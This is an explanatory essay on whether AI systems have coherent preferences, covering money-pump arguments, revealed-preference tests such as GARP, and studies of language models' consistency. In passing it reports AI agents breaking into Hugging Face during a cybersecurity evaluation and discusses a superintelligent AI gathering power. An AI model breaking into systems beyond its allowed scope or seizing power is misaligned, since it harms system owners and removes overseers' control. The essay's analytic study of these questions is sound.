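A language model learns to predict text, and the style of a text is evidence about who wrote it. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that a perfect predictor of text can be incoherent across contexts for this reason. Suppose two authors have written equal amounts. One always asserts some claim and the other always denies it. The first writes in a formal style 80% of the time, and the second does so 20% of the time. Given a formal text, the probability that it comes from the first author is

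(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 80% after a formal opening and 20% after an informal one. If these probabilities are used as prices for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true, a trader can buy the contract for 20 cents in an informal chat and sell it for 80 cents in a formal one, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the first author uses the formal style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the guaranteed profit is ρ dollars per contract. More data or a larger model would not reduce this profit, because the predictor is already perfect.

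The predictor has made no mistake in estimating how the author of each text would continue, because the two styles do point to different authors. "The author of this formal text asserts the claim" and "the author of this informal text asserts the claim" are different events, so their probabilities can differ without conflict. They conflict only if we treat both as the probability that the claim is true. Dragonevskiy accepts that a predictor can rationally use style as evidence. He requires a single price only across contexts that whoever deploys the model has declared to have the same meaning. The proof shows that prediction alone doesn't guarantee a single price, but the deployer must still decide which contexts are equivalent.

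The theorem describes an ideal predictor, but companies usually train chatbots further to answer questions. Dragonevskiy therefore also tested four small chatbots. He asked each about the same claims in Russian, with yes or no as the answer, and in English, with true or false. He reports profit per unit staked, which is half the gap between the probabilities a chatbot gave in the two languages. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 0.151, a gap of about 30 percentage points. Larger models from the same family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.021 and 0.064. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but very inconsistent about which of two mountains is higher.

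Dragonevskiy had planned to judge the models mainly by their consistency within one format, and they passed easily on that measure. He identified the gap between formats only afterwards. The language and the answer format also changed together, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to language.

Asking for a mountain's height in Russian instead of English should count only as a change of wording, because the height is the same. Preferences are less clear, because an assistant that recommends different restaurants in the two languages may be inferring something about the user's tastes. A tester can check this by stating the user's tastes, location and budget in both languages. If the recommendations still differ, that inference no longer explains much, and the tester has better grounds for calling the difference a reversal.

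### Earlier conversation

Filbry and colleagues ran their questions both in separate chats and one after another in the same chat. Besides paraphrases, they tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and whether a less demanding event gets at least as high a probability as a more demanding one, with ten scenarios for each of the three tests. In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half the scenarios. In a single chat, violations fell to three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini and one for Gemma.

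The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that persists from one chat to the next. Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation, because a model that sees its answer to the first wording can pass the paraphrase test by repeating the number.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect without any earlier conversation. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 events in a single question, its incoherence almost disappeared. Whether the model counts as coherent therefore depends on whether the tester requires agreement within one session or across sessions. Agreement within one session may be enough for a long project that stays in one conversation. A company whose assistant talks to thousands of customers separately needs agreement across sessions, and should test for it in separate chats.

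## Can exploitation or training show which outcomes matter to an AI?

A company may want its assistant to give consistent answers across thousands of separate chats, but the assistant may not treat those chats as equivalent. Some theorists think a tester doesn't have to stipulate which differences matter to an agent. They expect an agent that distinguishes too many outcomes to lose money to traders or marks in training until it stops making the distinctions that cause the losses. A tester could then use a short list of outcomes because capable agents would ignore any finer differences.

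### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues in two steps that we should expect capable AI systems to be coherent. First, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes accept a loss it could have avoided, such as paying three pennies to get back its own apple. Second, whatever makes an agent very capable, such as training or its own efforts to improve, will also tend to remove such losses. So a sufficiently optimised agent should look coherent to us.

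The conclusion concerns how coherent the agent looks to humans. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. A powerful AI may still be going in circles somewhere, but humans are unlikely to spot a circle that is too hard for the AI to avoid. Shah describes the same reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the 2018 essay that contains his construction: if we could notice the AI's mistake, so could the AI. The AI might leave the mistake alone if fixing it weren't worth the trouble, but then we shouldn't expect to find a way to exploit it.

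This reasoning assumes that we and the AI agree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose the agent starts with an apple worth v pennies to it and m pennies in cash. Write k for whatever the three swaps are worth to it in themselves. Its position is worth

v + m before the trades

v + m − 3 + k after them

The agent has lost only if k is less than 3. If k is 5, it has paid 3 pennies for something worth 5. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline may say "Aha, I money pumped you!", but the traveller wanted to see Paris and come back.

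A money pump therefore can't show that the apple at the end is the same outcome as the apple at the start. The tester has to assume they are the same outcome, or at least that k is small, before calling the trades a loss.

The tester can get some evidence by describing the whole circuit in advance and offering it as a package for three pennies. An agent that values the swaps for their own sake should accept. If it refuses the package but accepts each swap when offered separately, it probably doesn't value the circuit. Someone could still claim that the agent enjoys only surprise swaps, but the tester can check that claim in the same way.

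### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes another step of the argument, saying no theorem shows that agents that can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available to them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links utility functions to axioms, but it does not show that an agent that violates those axioms will lose money.

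An agent can avoid such losses without having complete preferences. Suppose it prefers a good apple to a bruised one, but neither has a preference nor is indifferent between a banana and either apple. It might swap the good apple for the banana and then the banana for the bruised apple, which would leave it worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Under that rule, it would refuse the bruised apple and keep the banana, because it has already given up the good apple.

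The same agent may still swap a banana for a bruised apple on a day when it started with the banana. Over the two days its choices imply, if we read every swap as a preference:

v(banana) ≥ v(apple)

v(bruised apple) ≥ v(banana)

v(apple) > v(bruised apple)

No values fit all three lines, so the agent fails a coherence test with these three outcomes. Yet no trader could exploit it on either day, so being safe from exploitation doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass a coherence test.

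Some defenders replied that people use "coherence theorems" for a wider group of results. Thornley answers that the label doesn't matter, because none of the usual candidates contains the missing claim. A more substantial reply is that the agent becomes exploitable if it ignores the options it turned down earlier. That is correct, but it adds an assumption about memory, and a capable AI could presumably remember its last trade.

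Some theorems do have clear consequences for behaviour if we fix the outcomes first. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that moves between states deterministically and cares only about its state at some final time. In the three-town example, suppose travel is free, the agent can get from any town to any other in a day, and its policy is to stay where it is. In San Francisco it could go to either of the other towns but doesn't, so San Francisco must be at least as good a final town as they are. The same holds in San Jose and Berkeley, so all three must be equally good. If the tester has ruled out indifference between the towns, this agent fails the test. But an agent that dislikes travelling would follow the same policy, and it would fail only because the theorem doesn't allow preferences about travel itself.

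### Training that marks down circles

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2026 comment on Shah's essay. He accepted that an agent could in principle very strongly prefer histories with circular trades. But if developers train an AI by reinforcement learning and grade it on later results, training will remove strategies that run in circles because they get worse grades. Natural selection does something similar to animals, which is why most of them behave in daily life as if they had ranked their desires.

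This effect could be strong. Suppose a trading program is at first equally likely to go round the fruit circle or keep its apple. Training grades only its wealth at the end of the day, and each round of training cuts the odds of circling by a tenth. After 50 rounds the odds are 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 to 194. The tester then has a reason to think k is below 3 for this program, instead of having to assume it.

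Another commenter replied that the argument for dangerous AI needs two claims. The first is that the AI cares about "outcomes", which here means future results rather than how they come about. The second is that a highly capable AI that cares about future results will behave in the ways theorists fear. The commenter agreed that training can make the first claim true. Developers already reward models for completing tasks whose results a program can check, and the commenter strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about results. But this is a prediction about how people will train AI, and Shah's objection was that it doesn't follow from the theorems.

 

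The two comments are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the phrase "coherence arguments" covers predictions about training. Yudkowsky has given a good reason to expect trained agents to pay to go in circles less often, and that reason depends on facts about their training. This helps testers, who can often find out what the training graded.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Shah's essay, thinks Yudkowsky originally claimed only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. On this reading, Shah refuted something Yudkowsky hadn't said. Kosoy agrees, though, that the claim is vacuous without further constraints, and thinks researchers should look for the right assumptions to add.

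The commenter who asked for two parts also imagined a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils want share prices to show their favourite silly numbers and don't care about ending the term with fake money, so they pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that pupils who traded consistently would then set the prices. This is a fair point about markets, but it shows only that the remaining traders handle money consistently. They might still want silly numbers, since a pupil could trade shrewdly all term to pay for one afternoon of them.

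Yudkowsky's real-world example was the July 2026 attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. He argues that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to manage it. Such an attack requires many steps that build on one another, so it is evidence that the agents were not like Shah's twitching robot. It is much weaker evidence about which outcomes they valued, because agents with quite different aims could have had reason to break in.

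In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticises attempts to explain the attack by instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek things like resources and control. Arepo thinks the idea is too vaguely defined to have predicted much.

### Grace's argument from inside the agent

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but says this doesn't make coherence irrelevant to what an AI will do. A consideration can make some behaviour much less likely without making it impossible. An agent whose behaviour looks coherent may also still have conflicting preferences.

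Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so they don't set off. Both cars stay still for now, but the second will probably drive away once its couple agree.

An AI can be in the second couple's position. Grace's Assistant-Bot agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it paid extra for. It may like that exact sequence of deals. But if its actual motives are to get the user a good membership and to save money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason, by its own standards, to change.

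Grace describes three ways such pressure could work: the agent may reform itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. Grace also expects reform to make agents more goal-directed on average, because conflicting efforts waste resources. For example, a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans will get less done than one that sticks to a plan.

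None of this removes a distinction that the agent really cares about. Grace gives the example of a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature is coherent, so it faces no internal pressure to change. But if an AI had preferences like these, its owner might still want to change them. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money. This pressure comes from the owner's view that a red ball is the same outcome every day, and it will push the AI towards the owner's list of outcomes, whatever that list is.

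In the discussion that followed, Shah and Grace found that they largely agreed. Both think an agent that already has some weak drive towards results may have reason to pursue them more consistently. But Shah doubts that being intelligent leads an agent to have any such drive in the first place. For instance, Shah questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

Ngo objected instead that nobody can yet say what an agent's internal preferences are, independently of its behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to the "health points" of a character in a computer game. Real people have something like health, and more of it is better, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximise health points would learn nothing about livers. If Ngo is right, a tester can't yet use Grace's argument to choose between two lists of outcomes, because that would require knowing which distinctions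 the agent makes internally.

The strength of the pressure toward coherence is also unknown. Grace notes that people still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Grace also doubts that a truly incoherent creature must, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

### When immunity isn't worth the price

Bales questions whether a capable AI would make itself immune to exploitation. Immunity is useful only if someone would otherwise exploit the AI, and achieving it has drawbacks, such as requiring extra computation.

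Suppose an agent has a chance q of meeting a money pump at each choice, would lose L pennies to it, and could prevent the loss by spending c pennies on checking every choice. Checking pays only if

qL > c

If one choice in 10,000 is part of a money pump that takes three pennies, checking every choice for pumps saves the agent at most 0.0003 pennies per choice on average. The agent might do better to accept the occasional loss, or to stop dealing with anyone who has just taken its money. Either way, it could remain incoherent about choices that rarely come up. A tester who invents unusual choices in a laboratory may therefore find preference cycles that cost the agent almost nothing in ordinary use.

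An inconsistency matters more if a trader can find it and exploit it repeatedly. An AI that manages a large fund would face many such traders, so we should expect it to be more consistent about prices than about holiday destinations.

### What the training graded and what the agent values

Training changes an agent based on the rewards it receives, and agents with different values can receive the same rewards. The maze network earned nearly the same reward in training for going to the corner as for going to the cheese, so its rewards couldn't show which of the two it had learned to seek.

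*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an account in which training strengthens or weakens "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions. One such pattern makes a robot grab any trash it sees near the centre of its view. A robot with this pattern might get full marks for tidying a room without valuing a tidy room.

What is graded also determines whether training discourages circles. Suppose a room contains ten pieces of trash. If the robot gets a point for each piece it picks up, it can collect all ten, tip out the bin and collect them again to score 20. Training would then encourage a circular history. If the grade is instead how tidy the room is at the end, minus the electricity used, the second round lowers the grade because it uses electricity without making the room any tidier. Yudkowsky's argument holds only for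 the second kind of grading.

Even grading an AI by its results doesn't show that it cares only about the final outcome. A discussion of *Foom and doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of aligning advanced AI, compares two desires a superintelligent AI might have about a person. If it wants the person to end up with power, it might lock them somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over later. If it wants them to keep power continuously, it can't do that. The second desire concerns the whole period, yet it could survive just as well as the first if the AI modified itself or built a successor. A test that checks only the final outcome may not distinguish the two AIs if neither had an opportunity to lock anyone up.

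### Which distinctions a tester can drop

These pressures best support a narrow restriction. If training repeatedly graded an agent on its final results, penalized it for wasting resources and gave it chances to end up back where it started, a tester can reasonably treat the start and end of a wasteful loop as the same outcome, apart from the resources lost. The restriction applies to tasks like those in training, and a tester can check it by offering the agent the whole loop as a single choice.

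We have moderate support for assuming that an AI values a dollar the same in many contexts when it trades with competitors who would profit from any inconsistency. We have less support for assuming that an agent cares only about the state of the world on some final date, because an agent with goals about the whole period can get the same grades in training.

Exploitation and training give a tester almost no grounds for accepting or rejecting a distinction that causes the agent no loss. When GPT-OSS 20B gave circular answers about an athlete, an executive and an old woman, it paid no money and no trader profited. Unless its training graded answers to questions of that kind, a tester can't use either exploitation or training to decide whether "the athlete" is one outcome or two.

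## How much can a given test rule out?

The *empirical content* of a hypothesis is what it rules out. A tester who can't prove that "the athlete" is one outcome can still work out how much that assumption matters by counting how many patterns of answers fail the test with the assumption and how many fail without it.

### Counting patterns of answers

Suppose an agent chooses once from every pair on a list, and the tester reads each choice as a strict preference. Each pair doubles the number of possible patterns of answers, and each way of ranking the options fits exactly one of them. The rest contain cycles. Longer lists exclude a larger share:

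| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |

For the 50 accident victims on Chawla and colleagues' list, fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ possible patterns of pairwise choices fits a ranking, so an agent that tossed a coin for each pair would never pass in practice.

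Now suppose the agent goes through all six pairs of a four-option list twice, in two different contexts. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible patterns, and the number that pass depends on what the tester counts as the same outcome:

| What counts as the same outcome | Patterns that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same option, whatever the menu or context | 24 | 0.6% |
| The same option on the same menu, in either context | 64 | 1.6% |
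| The same option in the same context, on any menu | 576 | 14.1% |
| The same option on the same menu in the same context | 4,096 | 100% |

The top row is the model u(o), which has one ranking for both contexts. The second row only requires the agent to give the same six answers in both contexts, and those answers may contain cycles. The third row is u(o, c), which allows any of the 24 rankings in each context. It permits 24 times as many patterns as u(o) but still excludes 3,520. Labelling outcomes with both the menu and the context excludes nothing, because no outcome then appears more than once.

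A test can repeat outcomes and still be impossible to fail. Suppose a tester compares the first accident victim with the second, the second with the third, and so on up to the fiftieth. All but the first and last victims appear twice, yet every pattern of answers fits some ranking, because each new answer only places one more victim above or below the previous one. If the tester adds a fiftieth question comparing the last victim with the first, the questions form a loop, and two of the 2⁵⁰ possible patterns fail, one for each direction round the loop. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to how much a test can rule out.

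### Choices from a budget

Economists often ask people to spend a budget, because one purchase can be more informative than one choice from a pair. An agent that buys a bundle of goods has turned down every other bundle it could afford, so economists say the bundle it bought is *revealed preferred* to the others. The preference is strict over any bundle that cost less, since the agent could have bought that bundle and had money left for something more.

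The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids loops in these comparisons. If a chain of comparisons leads from bundle x to bundle y, the agent must never have bought y when x would have cost less. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases maximise some utility function for which more is better. Whenever such a function fits, one with diminishing returns also fits, so assuming diminishing returns rules out nothing further.

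The theorem can't rule out any pattern of purchases without assumptions about the outcomes. The goods and how the agent values them must stay the same from one purchase to the next. The agent must also prefer more to less, because otherwise a constant utility function would fit any purchases.

Here is a violation. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a banana costs 2, and the agent buys two apples and four bananas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys four apples and two bananas.

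| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 bananas (bought on Monday) | 10 | 8 |
| 4 apples, 2 bananas (bought on Tuesday) | 8 | 10 |

Each day the agent could have bought the other bundle and kept 2. Write u₁ and u₂ for the values of Monday's and Tuesday's bundles, and λ₁ and λ₂ for what an extra unit of money is worth to the agent on each day. An equivalent form of GARP, known as the Afriat inequalities, requires

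u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁

u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if extra money has any value. If extra money had no value, equal values for the two bundles would satisfy the inequalities.

Distinguishing goods by date removes the violation. If a Monday apple and a Tuesday apple are different goods, Tuesday's bundle wasn't on sale on Monday, so the agent didn't turn it down. A simple utility function can then explain both purchases. Suppose the agent wants fruit in sets of one apple and two bananas on Monday, and in sets of two apples and one banana on Tuesday. Two sets cost exactly 10 on each day, so both purchases are the best it could make.

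### Measuring the size of a failure

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and one mistake among hundreds of purchases can cause a fail. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious the failure is. The tester picks a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a bundle as turned down only if it would have cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains.

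In the fruit example, the other bundle would have cost 8 and the agent spent 10, so the comparison counts only if

8 ≤ 10e, or e ≥ 0.8

For any e above 0.8, both comparisons are strict and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, both become ties, which are consistent with valuing the two bundles equally, so the index is 0.8. With dated goods there is no violation, and the same purchases score 1.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes an alternative measure, the profit a trader could make from the agent. The trader buys Monday's bundle at Tuesday's prices for 8 and sells it to the agent at Monday's prices for 10, then buys Tuesday's bundle at Monday's prices for 8 and sells it to the agent at Tuesday's prices for 10. The total profit is 4, a fifth of the 20 that the agent spends.

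Andrews points out that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose apples and bananas each cost 1, and the agent buys four apples and six bananas for 10, when six apples and four bananas would have cost the same. The price of apples then rises to 2, and the agent buys six apples and four bananas for 16, when its earlier bundle would have cost 14. These purchases violate GARP, but setting e even slightly below 1 removes the first comparison and therefore the violation. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range almost surely prevents such ties if the agent always spends its whole budget and each purchase depends only on its own prices and income. A language model that can see its earlier purchases may not meet the last condition.

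### Would a random agent fail?

When purchases satisfy GARP, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or "almost anything goes", as Beatty and Crawford (2011) put it in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* To find out, we need the test's *power*, the probability that it detects incoherence in an agent that is incoherent in a specified way. Researchers usually measure power against an agent that spends at random, an approach Bronars (1987) introduced in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. In the simplest version, the agent is equally likely to choose any way of spending its whole budget.

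We can calculate this power exactly for the two days of fruit shopping, if the agent may buy fractions of a fruit. On Monday it can buy anything from ten apples to five bananas, and on Tuesday anything from five apples to ten bananas. The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ of each fruit. The agent violates GARP only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ apples on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ bananas on Tuesday. A random agent does each of these a third of the time, so the power is

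1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

The test would therefore pass a random agent eight times out of nine.

Andrews's point was that if an agent passes, no further analysis of the same choices could fault it. That is also true of the two fruit purchases, but they provide very little information. A test can be exhaustive in this sense and still have no power. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note that nobody can violate GARP if the budget lines never cross, as when prices stay the same and only the agent's income changes.

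Andreoni and colleagues calculated the power of two experiments on people, meaning how often random choices would fail the test. The power was 75% when participants divided money between themselves and a partner, and 91% when they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. These figures fall to 59% and 80% if the tester forgives small violations and counts only an efficiency index below 0.95 as a failure.

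The real participants failed 9% of the time in the first experiment and 44% in the second. To compare such results, economists often use a measure from Selten's *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*:

m = r − a

The score is r − a, where r is the share of observations that fit the theory and a is the share of all possible observations that would fit it. For budget tests, a is one minus the power against random choice. The experiment on sharing scores 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66, and the one on gambles scores 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47. If everyone passed the fruit test, it would score 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. A test that labels every outcome with its menu and context scores 1 − 1 = 0.

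Selten's measure can also compare outcome spaces. Suppose we test many agents on four options in two contexts, and half of them fit a single ranking while 90% fit a separate ranking for each context. The single ranking scores 0.50 − 0.006, or about 0.49. The separate rankings score 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76, which is higher even though they allow more patterns of choice. If only 60% of the agents had fitted separate rankings, those rankings would have scored 0.46, less than the single ranking.

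Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, account for power within the test by starting from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly. They conclude that the consumer is approximately maximising utility only if the data reject that hypothesis. By this standard, passing the fruit test would be very weak evidence of utility maximisation, because random spending passes so often.

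### Agents that aren't random

A test with high power against random choice may still miss other kinds of incoherence. Andreoni and colleagues note that budget lines may cross far from the bundles people actually buy. They therefore also consider artificial participants, drawing each purchase at random from those of real participants on the same budget. In one small example, random spending violates GARP about 12% of the time. The artificial participants violate it 25% of the time if the real purchases lie near the crossing on the right sides, and never if they lie elsewhere. A tester could construct artificial participants in the same way from the answers a language model gives in different runs.

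Some simple habits pass every budget test. An agent that always spends half its money on apples and half on bananas maximises the number of apples multiplied by the number of bananas, so it satisfies GARP at any prices. It never needs to compare the prices, and uses them only to work out how much fruit its money buys. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an agent weighs one good against another.

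### Budget tests of language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. The model divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds with different prices. The task had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. In 100 runs of each version, the model satisfied GARP 95, 89, 81 and 92 times respectively, and its average efficiency index was at least 0.997 in every version. People given the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

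The test had high power, since 99.9% of simulated random agents violated GARP. Selten's measure for the risky assets is therefore about 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the model's answers imply that it put more points on the cheaper good instead of dividing them equally.

The model did much worse when the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point. Its average index fell to 0.901 for the risky assets and 0.698 for sharing with a stranger. The index also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when the model had to pick from eleven listed bundles. A utility function that varies with the wording can't explain these failures, because the wording stayed the same throughout each set of 25 rounds.

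Chen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar price format may have led the model to fall back on equal splits, which are common in its training text. That can't be the whole explanation, since equal splits of the points would have earned a perfect score.

Two years later, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the tasks on risk and sharing with four models. These were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered the 25 questions one at a time and could see its earlier answers. The average efficiency indices were:

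| Model | Risk | Sharing | Risk, all questions at once | Sharing, all questions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.756 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.739 | 0.889 |

To check the power of the test, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that divided their points at random in all 25 rounds. These agents scored significantly lower than every model on both tasks in the one-at-a-time version. This shows that the models weren't spending at random, but a difference in averages doesn't show how often a random agent would pass. Chen and colleagues' figure of 99.9%, from a very similar design, is more informative about that.

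Putting all 25 questions in one prompt made the two small models much less coherent and hardly affected the larger ones. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when they asked for all its forecasts at once. The two studies used different tasks and models, so we can't say which difference matters. The small models also scored lower when they chose from a list of 21 bundles, as GPT-3.5 had with a shorter list. Assigning personas, such as an age or an occupation, made no significant difference to any of the four models, whereas Wen found that personas reduced consistency.

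### Do richer tests rule out more?

Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues' test was powerful enough for its purpose, but notes that it had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Andrews expects GARP to have "more bite" in richer settings, which are easy to create when testing a language model. A human experiment with three goods and 50 budgets gives some support for this. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports that only 20 of the experiment's 154 participants satisfied GARP, and that the average efficiency index across all participants was 0.870.

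Adding goods can make a test rule out less, even though adding budgets helps it rule out more. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that if the number of budgets stays fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share of random choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, the share is 82% with two goods and 95% with three. In their simulations, where prices varied as much as in American shopping records, over 90% of random agents passed with ten budgets once there were nine goods. With 50 budgets, 95% passed once there were 20 goods.

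A violation requires at least one bundle to be weighted towards goods that were relatively more expensive when the agent bought them than on another occasion. Random spending spread over many goods is rarely weighted heavily towards any group of them, just as a hundred coin tosses rarely give eighty heads. The result therefore depends partly on the agents being random, because their spending becomes more even as goods are added. An agent that always spent everything on the most expensive good would have bundles weighted as far as possible towards expensive goods, and a test with many goods could still easily detect its violations.

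A test can rule out more if the tester assumes more about the agent's preferences. With 24 goods and ten budgets, Crawford and Tian found that 99.96% of random agents passed. They then assumed that the goods fall into six groups of four, and that the agent's preferences within each group don't depend on what it buys from the other groups. At most 7% of random agents passed this stricter test. The assumption would need its own justification, since it would be false for an agent that wants pasta only when it has sauce, if pasta and sauce were in different groups.

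If a test makes strong enough assumptions, an agent can fail it with a single purchase. Suppose the "apples" are dollars that the agent receives if a fair coin lands heads, and the "bananas" are dollars that it receives if the coin lands tails. At Monday's prices, the agent pays 10 for $2 on heads and $4 on tails. It could have bought $4 on heads and $2 on tails for 8. If it cares only about how much money it gets and with what probability, the two options are equally good to it, and it has paid 2 more than necessary. This purchase alone doesn't violate GARP, because GARP treats a dollar on heads and a dollar on tails as different goods.

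Andrews recommends Echenique and Saito's condition for choices of this kind. It requires one set of probabilities and one utility function for money to fit all the purchases, and the tester must work out the probabilities. The condition is stricter than GARP, but the single purchase above would still pass, because the agent might believe that tails is more likely. The tester can rule out that belief only by assuming that the agent accepts the stated odds. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied this condition, or a similar one, to a language model.

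## What have tests of language models found, and under which assumptions?

In a budget test, the tester controls the goods and their prices. In most tests of language models' preferences, the tester instead describes two situations in words and asks the model which one it prefers. The outcome space is then a list of sentences, and the tester assumes that each sentence stands for the same outcome every time it appears.

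### Five hundred possible events

The most influential test of this kind is in *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones. In each question, they showed the model two events, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the events.

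The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with random pairs, then kept adding pairs in which the two events seemed about equally good and had appeared in few questions so far.

A model may choose x over y seven times out of ten, which no fixed utilities can explain. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which each event's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the utilities of different events vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is

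P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are ½, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

Mazeika and colleagues took a good fit as evidence of coherence. For models that scored higher on MMLU, a standard test of capability, the fitted utilities more accurately predicted the favourite in pairs that had not been used in the fitting. Cycles were also rarer in more capable models, occurring in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples in the largest ones. An agent that chose its favourite in each pair at random would have cycles in 25% of triples.

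The tester could overturn this pass by merging outcomes. GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it prefers saving more people from any one country to saving fewer. These preferences are consistent if American and Japanese lives are different outcomes. If a life saved is the same outcome whatever the person's nationality, GPT-4o fails, because it prefers five lives to one when all are Japanese, but one life to five when the one is Japanese and the five are American.

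Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a separate utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable.

This comparison assumes that two ways of measuring the gap between outcomes agree, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee. The theorem measures the gap by the gambles an agent will accept, as with the traveller's holiday in Bangkok, while a Thurstonian model measures it by how rarely the agent changes its choice between them. If the two scales differ, an agent that maximises expected utility perfectly could still score badly in this comparison.

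### Answers that depend on the order

Even large models sometimes answer "A" whichever event is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so these answers become a 50% preference, which they interpret as indifference. GPT-4o's answers provide some support for this interpretation. It answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000.

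A tester could check this interpretation by raising the sum slightly. An agent that wants more money and is indifferent between the car and $3,000 should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders, it can't be indifferent both times, because the extra $500 would then be worth nothing to it. It may have no settled preference over a range of prices, like Thornley's agent with the banana and the two apples. In a Thurstonian model, this would appear as a small error in the fit.

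Averaging over both orders also makes an agent that always answers "A" look perfectly coherent. Each option in every pair is chosen 50% of the time, and giving all 500 outcomes the same mean utility fits that result exactly. Mazeika and colleagues partly guard against this by measuring how decisive each language model is, and they found that larger models were more decisive.

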